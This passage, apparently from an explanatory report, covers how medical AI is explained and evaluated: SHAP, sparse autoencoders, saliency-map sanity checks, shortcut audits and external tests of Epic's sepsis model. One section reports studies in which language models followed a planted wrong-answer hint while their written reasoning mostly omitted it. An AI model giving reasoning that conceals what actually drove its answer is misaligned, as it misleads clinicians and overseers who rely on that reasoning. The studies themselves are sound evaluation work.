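| Age added first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50 points, which is the difference between this patient's risk and the average. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values. They also need a way to represent an absent input. Many substitute values from other patients, which can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

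Even exact Shapley values leave out a lot. A second model might give 40% for high lactate alone, 30% for old age alone and 60% for both. A patient with both would get the same Shapley values as before, 30 and 20, but the two models' predictions for a younger patient with high lactate would differ by ten percentage points. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that SHAP shows which inputs mattered most but not what the model has learned about them. Researchers still rely heavily on SHAP. *Machine learning prediction model for respiratory failure in patients with asthma* (2026) calls it a critical step in bringing AI into clinical practice, although the paper's model uses only five laboratory results, few enough that a readable model would be worth trying.

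When prompted to reason step by step, a language model writes an explanation, called a "chain of thought", that reads much like a colleague's notes on a case. But the model generates this text in the same way as any other text, so the steps don't necessarily describe the calculation behind the answer.

Researchers can also look for human-readable features inside a network. Each layer turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers; in one common design, the last list before the answer has 1,024. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A program called a sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the list, a, as a sum of patterns:

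a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present in this X-ray. In training, the program minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the fs, so that most of them are zero for any one image. An image might activate 50 of 8,000 patterns, for example. Researchers then look at the images in which a given pattern, such as number 712, is strongest. If all these images show a chest drain, they label the pattern "chest drain", set f₇₁₂ to zero and check whether the model's answer changes.

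The label is a person's guess from a limited number of pictures, and the approximation loses part of the original list, possibly the part that matters. The method also requires access to the network's internal numbers. Afolabi and colleagues tested proprietary language models, so they could only recommend this kind of analysis as future work on open ones.

### Do heat maps describe the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps describe the model they are meant to explain. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a saliency map that described the model should have changed completely.

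Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however much they randomised. Maps from some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, changed only partly. After the researchers randomised several blocks, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its numerical values had changed a great deal. Someone judging the map by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation, even though the model no longer worked.

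In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, but Guided Backprop still produced plausible maps that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would outline the heart and ribs whether or not the model had learned anything about disease.

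Guided Backprop may be better than its reputation suggests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to identify one or the other. Guided Backprop then highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Passing either version of the test shows only that a map depends on the model. The map can still be wrong about which parts of the image mattered.

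Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) made a more practical comparison using chest X-rays in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They asked radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding and compared the outlines with the maps from seven saliency methods. A second group of radiologists marked the same images, to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its hit rate, which is how often the most intense point on the map fell inside the first group's outline, was on average 29% lower than the second group's, and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. When measured by how much the outlines overlapped, it beat the second group on two of the ten findings.

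The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on its map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have misrepresented which part of the image the model used, or the model may have relied on something else in the image that tends to accompany a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, and a clinician looking at one such map can't either. The first explanation would be a reason to ignore the map, and the second a reason to distrust the model. The maps were also more accurate when the model was more confident, so they tend to be worst on the uncertain cases where a doctor would most want help.

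### Does written reasoning describe the model?

Heat maps are mostly used to explain older tools. Explanations of generative tools are usually text, and two studies from 2026 tested whether such text accurately describes how medical language models reach their answers.

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 exam-style medical questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps.

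That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because an exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could lose one and still answer correctly. Afolabi and colleagues describe their method as giving a lower bound for this reason. They also report that blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it turned right ones wrong, which they take as likely evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers that could be corrected, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

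Their test with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by between 65 and 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. A doctor could read persuasive reasoning from symptoms and test results without learning that the model had copied its conclusion from the letter.

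Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger study of 14 models. They changed one clinical detail in a question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one question, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The rate ranged from 26% to 96% between models.

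Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer usually wasn't a mistake. A model might also process a detail but leave it out of its reasoning as irrelevant, as a busy doctor would. Xu and colleagues therefore ran two further tests that don't depend on what the reasoning mentions. In the first, they cut the models' reasoning short, deleted steps or swapped a key word, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the second, nine of the models answered without any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as before.

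Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes what did drive the answer, which their tests can't establish. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, identifies a problem with such experiments. A model may change its answer after researchers alter its reasoning because it follows whatever text they give it, which would make the reasoning look more important than it is. This doesn't undermine Xu and colleagues' main result, since their models' answers mostly stayed the same.

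A bigger limitation is that the results may not apply to harder problems. If a model can answer an exam question just as well without reasoning, it is unsurprising that damaging the reasoning makes no difference. A model working through a complicated case that it can't solve in one step may well depend on what it writes. The 11 models with readable reasoning were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the 14 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The results are a good reason not to assume that written reasoning describes how a model reaches its answer, but they don't show that it never does.

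### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Even a truthful explanation helps clinicians only if they notice the flaws it reveals in the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

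Everyone began with two cases without AI, to measure their ordinary accuracy, which was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see a heat map with each prediction. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

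| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Out of 100 diagnoses, clinicians got about 73 right on their own, 62 with the biased model, and 64 with the biased model and a heat map. The 2.3-point gain from heat maps could easily be chance, because its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would recover only part of the roughly 11 points lost with the biased model.

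The researchers had tried to make the faults easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were completely focused on areas unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. The lost accuracy came mainly from a drop in specificity, so the added errors were mostly clinicians accepting diagnoses of illnesses the patients didn't have.

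Inexperience could be part of the reason. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. Training might help them read the heat maps. The experiment was also an online survey with no real patient at stake, and half the participants were 34 or younger. A clinician at work can examine the patient again or ask a radiologist, but has less time to study a heat map. The researchers suggested that a description in words might work better than a picture. Language models can now supply one for almost any output, but judging by the hint experiment, it may omit what misled the model. A doctor could at least notice if a heat map highlighted the wrong part of the chest.

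### How researchers used explanations to find shortcuts

Explanations have worked better for people who are looking for faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models the same way to find out what they had learned.

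The training data was a reason for suspicion. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore identify the disease perfectly in this data by using any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not. The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

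DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the two collections. The researchers also trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed the letters.

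These pictures were only clues, so the team tested them by changing the X-rays. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction they expected. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggested that the models were using the patient's position in the picture. These tests are much stronger evidence than a heat map because they show how the output changes when the suspected cause changes.

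The Spanish X-rays had already exposed the model's poor performance, and a hospital that tested it locally would probably have rejected it without needing an explanation. The explanations showed why it performed poorly, which tells a developer what to fix. Developers who know about the letters can remove them, as *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025) did by blanking the borders of some of its test X-rays.

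DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external testing can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, equally well in both sets of data. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a model could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. This shortcut would be a problem even if it worked at every hospital, because the doctor already knows the patient's sex and the model would be presenting that information as a new finding in the lungs. The model would also fail as soon as the pattern of infection changed.

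Auditors can sometimes find a shortcut without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested the data directly, using models built to respond to a single irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a model can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, the data contains a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Testing the data takes less work than examining every model trained on it, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

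### An audit of skin-lesion classifiers

Heat maps are of little use for skin lesions, because the features that matter, such as colour and texture, often overlap or cover the entire picture. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, using counterfactual images, which are pictures altered slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

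For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to turn a photograph into two pictures, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. They adjusted the training so that the generative models would change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs, without knowing which picture was which, and recorded every difference they noticed.

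The most common difference, found in most pairs, was that the lesion was darker in one picture than in the other. The classifiers usually treated darker lesions as more dangerous, which is reassuring because dermatologists do too. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated lighter lesions as more dangerous in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, a type of image it had never been trained on. Hair on the surrounding skin, the texture of that skin and a pink tint over the picture have no obvious medical relevance, but each affected some of the classifiers, and not always in the same direction.

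Software can change the colour of a photograph without changing anything else, so the team tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker moved the output of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and that of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. Scanoma might therefore give a person a different answer under a warm lamp than by a window.

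Darker surrounding skin also pushed the classifiers towards a malignant result, most noticeably in one trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was skin tone or dim lighting, since the generated images might mix the two. Even a classifier that responds to lighting rather than skin tone could treat patients with dark skin differently, because a camera adjusted for light skin may record dark skin poorly.

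The audit had limits that better image generators won't remove. The dermatologists could record only differences that a person can see and describe, but a classifier may use patterns that nobody can describe. How often they noted a feature is also a poor guide to how much it affects the output. The team could run the colour experiment for only one of the features, because no reliable method existed for making other changes, such as adding hair, without altering the rest of the image. Generated images have since become more convincing, and experts in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) couldn't tell its generated photographs of the retina from real ones. But a realistic image can still mislead an auditor if it differs from the original in several ways at once.

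### Why auditors get more from an explanation than clinicians do

In both the COVID-19 study and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps of chest X-rays highlighted things that had nothing to do with the disease. The researchers in the first study found the fault, but most of the clinicians in the second apparently did not. The researchers were looking for shortcuts and could compare many maps. A single odd map could be an accident, but if 300 maps out of 1,000 highlight the letter in the corner, the pattern is hard to miss. Most importantly, the researchers could swap the letters and see what happened, which a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics can't do.

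A misleading explanation also does less harm in an audit than in patient care. An auditor who follows a false lead wastes some time, but a follow-up experiment will usually expose the error, whereas a clinician who trusts the explanation may treat the wrong disease. Neither should be very reassured by heat maps that show no fault, because an explanation method can miss one, as heat maps probably would have missed the pink tint.

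A hospital therefore shouldn't count a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning on the screen as protection against a faulty model. It would learn more by asking the vendor what faults its developers found using these methods, how they confirmed them, and what they changed.

Xu and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may help a reader check an answer even if it didn't produce that answer. Suppose a tool recommends stopping a drug because the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has doubled since Monday. The doctor can look up the two results in a few seconds, and the check is worth making whether or not the creatinine influenced the recommendation. It catches a false statement, but it can't reveal a hint that the model followed and didn't mention.

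## Do vendors' performance claims hold in hospitals?

Epic's sepsis score is one of the few commercial models that outside researchers have tested repeatedly, so Epic's claims about it are easier than most to compare with results in hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In its documents, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test and found an AUROC of 0.63.

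### The Michigan study and Epic's reply

The Michigan team used records from 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of these stays, about 7%. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 6,971 |
| Score reached 6 and the patient had sepsis | 843 |
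| Score reached 6, the patient had sepsis, and antibiotics were late | 183 |
| Patient had sepsis but the score did not flag it | 1,709 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the score had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Most of the 843 patients the score correctly flagged got antibiotics on time anyway. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

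Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the score. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that the score would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point, since late treatment of sepsis can kill. But a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts only by missing even more than the two-thirds of cases already missed. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

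Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, which is usually readable. If Epic is right, hundreds of hospitals could have read the formula, but they could not have learned from it how many of their own patients the model would miss.

The disagreement over the AUROC came mostly from how sepsis was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but its definition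 was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

A study by Cull and colleagues, cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), also supports this explanation. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was probably honest, but based on a definition of sepsis that few buyers would have asked about.

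### How a score can follow the doctor

Suppose a patient arrives at noon with a fever and seems confused. At one o'clock a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. The software registers the orders, and at 1.15 its score passes the threshold. At four o'clock a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. A study that counts every score before four o'clock will credit the model with a warning almost three hours ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score passed the threshold.

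Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so this could easily have happened. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

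| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the third row, where a warning would be most useful, the model did no better than guessing. The result was slightly below 0.5, possibly because the researchers used each patient's highest score. A patient who stays for days has more chances to get a high score than one whose doctor orders treatment within hours.

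The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates how much the model relied on doctors' orders. Early in a stay, the record holds little information of any kind, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Only the difference between the two falls, about 0.06, is evidence that the model relied on orders.

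*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary checks don't catch this problem. Developers look for data leakage, in which a model accidentally uses information from the future, but here the doctor's order was in the record when the software made its prediction. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and staff activity came close to published results for models using the full record. Deleting orders from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because worried staff also take measurements more often.

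The definition of the outcome can also depend on doctors' suspicions. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, normally requires cultures and antibiotics as evidence that someone suspected an infection. If doctors miss a case and do not order these, the patient does not count as having sepsis. If a model flagged this patient, the study would count the alert as false, even though hospitals want the model to catch cases that doctors miss.

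Version 1 gave little warning in a test in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Doctors and nurses received an alert in 7,183 of these visits. Sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of them, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital visit raised the number to 2,253 and the positive predictive value to 31.4%. But in half of those 2,253 visits the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

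When Becker's Hospital Review covered the Michigan timing study (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*), an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. Cull and colleagues, for example, found that the odds of a sepsis-related death in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues are cautious about this result. Staff who look harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody's treatment improves. An alert might still help by prompting a doctor who already suspects sepsis to start treatment sooner, but an accuracy study can't show whether it does.

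### Other hospitals and other Epic tools

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected outside tests of Epic's models published up to August 2025. The table covers the five models with more than one study.

| Model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests (95% confidence interval) |
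|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) |

Epic's figure was always higher than what the studies found, but the difference was not always large enough to matter. The deterioration index did about as well as Epic reported. The readmission model fell slightly short, partly because one study tested it only on patients taking intravenous antibiotics at home, and its performance in that group was close to chance. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer. In the third, on people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82, which is respectable but well below Epic's 0.89.

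The pooled sepsis figure of 0.65 is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests, because two of its 11 results come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods and the other nine come from a single study. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes that study as covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The 11 results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Version 1 had its two lowest results at the hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions), which have the most reason to want a sepsis alarm.

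### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees, which are harder to interpret, and let each hospital train the model on its own records. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using records from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits for this training. A small hospital might need several years to collect that many.

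Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had trained the new version locally. Some of these researchers had also worked on the 2021 study. For each system, they found the cutoff score that would identify 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
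|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the vendor's claim held up. The old version was still running in the background at all four systems, which allowed a direct comparison, and version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. The second row of the table matters most because it shows that performance dropped only slightly when the researchers discarded scores that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. For the cases version 2 detected, its median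 lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

The false alerts are still a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where most patients already have sepsis when they arrive, as at Emory and MetroHealth, than where patients develop it during a complicated stay.

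The last row of the table makes the results look better than they are. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a complete blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the score of 14 caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70). Many of the excluded cases may have been obvious to staff, but a buyer who reads "60% sensitivity" would not know that the figure leaves them out.

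Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then tested it there in a silent trial, so the alerts could not influence which patients got cultures and antibiotics. The trial covered 198,494 encounters and applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three resulting AUROCs: 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with the definition designed for public health surveillance.

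When sepsis was defined by Sepsis-3 and the threshold was set to best balance missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of cases. In the 2021 Michigan study, version 1 flagged 18% and caught 33%. The positive predictive value was about the same, at 11% for the model and 12% for version 1. The patients and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the model seems to catch more cases than version 1 without making alerts more reliable. Its positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

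Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test and reported no significant decline, but this slightly overstates their results. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 held steady when they counted only scores before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores before the first lactate order. In Kamran and colleagues' data, lactate was the first order in almost half of the stays with sepsis. The fall may partly reflect a change in which patients the calculation included, since a measure of precision rose at the same time. The four-system study is better evidence that version 2 can identify sepsis before clinicians act, because it combined all three kinds of order.

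A model can have a good AUROC and still give clinicians many false alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently in three Boston-area hospitals without training it locally. They first used the common method, which takes one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC was 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

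Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions, over 12 hours, and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The lack of local training could explain part of the difference, and so could the method, because Tuttle and colleagues used a harder test that compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Their hospitals would have to repeat the test on a locally trained version to separate the two explanations.

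Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 saves lives. Its better accuracy is still a good reason to replace version 1. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

Hospitals used Epic's score without an FDA clearance, but even among FDA-authorised devices, few appear to have a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found one for only about one in 350 authorised radiology devices and about one in ten authorised devices in all other fields combined.

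A device without a trial may still have a sound accuracy study, but the vendor usually ran that study itself. When it did, it chose the patients and the definition of the disease, as Epic did for its accuracy figure before 2021. Unlike Epic's figure, the device's figure has been through FDA review, and the reviewers could have objected to those choices.

Clearance also doesn't guarantee that a hospital will use the device the way the company did. The German test of IDx-DR, for example, didn't use pupil-widening drops.

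### A claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000

Researchers could check Epic's claim because a hospital's records eventually show who had sepsis. No such record exists for errors in AI-written text, so someone has to read the text to find them. This difficulty was behind the dispute between Texas and Pieces Technologies over the company's hospital summaries.

Pieces also advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations, which is the same rate it claimed for "severe" ones, written as a percentage. The company told Healthcare Dive that its system selected summaries at random, a second AI compared them with the medical record and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries. Pieces said that the industry had no standard way to classify such errors and that it had spent several years developing its own.

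The 2024 settlement included no fine. It lasts five years, although Pieces can ask to end it after one, and requires the company to tell customers about known uses of its products that could cause harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces accused the state of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Texas found severe errors that Pieces had missed or thought Pieces had too little evidence for its claims.

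The amount of evidence such a claim needs is easy to calculate. If a tool makes a severe error in a share p of its summaries, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, reviewers must check enough summaries to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p when p is small.

Under the rule of three, reviewers must check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If they find one, they need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630,000. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of 300,000 summaries would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

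Pieces had enough summaries, since it said it had generated more than 5.4 million, and it had a good reason to let software do the first reading. But the calculated rate then depends on how many errors the software misses. Suppose 300,000 summaries contain 30 severe hallucinations, and the screening AI flags three of them. If the physician confirms all three, the company calculates a rate of 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

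The company could check for this by having doctors read a random sample of the summaries the software did not flag. By the rule of three, if doctors read 3,000 of these and find no severe errors, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contain one. Planting severe errors in test summaries and counting how many the software catches would be more efficient, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

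The calculation also assumes that the reviewers choose summaries at random from the work the tool will do, and that the tool stays the same. If errors are concentrated in one group, such as patients with very long records, a sample with too few of those patients will underestimate the error rate.

### Errors in AI-written notes

Published tests of note-writing tools are far too small to support a claim like the one Pieces made. The 2026 test of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues covered 142 consultations. Even if it had found no errors, it would have supported only a claim that the error rate was below about 2%, and at least one note recorded a splint that nobody had applied.

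Kornblith's study found hallucinations in 42% of 100 emergency department summaries written by GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 52%, so hallucinations were common even allowing for the small sample. The sample was too small to measure precisely how often GPT-4 made the rarer errors that could do lasting harm. Reviewers found three, and if each was in a different summary, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even 0.6% is about 600 times the rate that Pieces advertised. This doesn't show that Pieces was wrong, because Pieces had its own software and review system and may have defined "severe" more narrowly. But it is a reason to ask any vendor with a similar claim how many outputs people have read.

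A hospital can do a useful check of its own by testing a more modest claim. If its doctors compare 300 randomly chosen notes with recordings of the consultations and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such notes is below 1%. In a hospital that produces 200,000 notes a year, up to 2,000 could still contain a severe error.

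## Does required disclosure help a hospital check a model?

Hospitals that bought the first version of Epic's sepsis score saw the AUROC that Epic had chosen to report, and no American rule entitled them to a fuller account of how Epic had tested it. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification of health records software, changed this with a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called "source attributes". Together they make up a model card, often compared to the nutrition label on food. ONC has withdrawn the requirement from 28 December 2026, just under two years after it took effect.

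### The 31 attributes

The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups.

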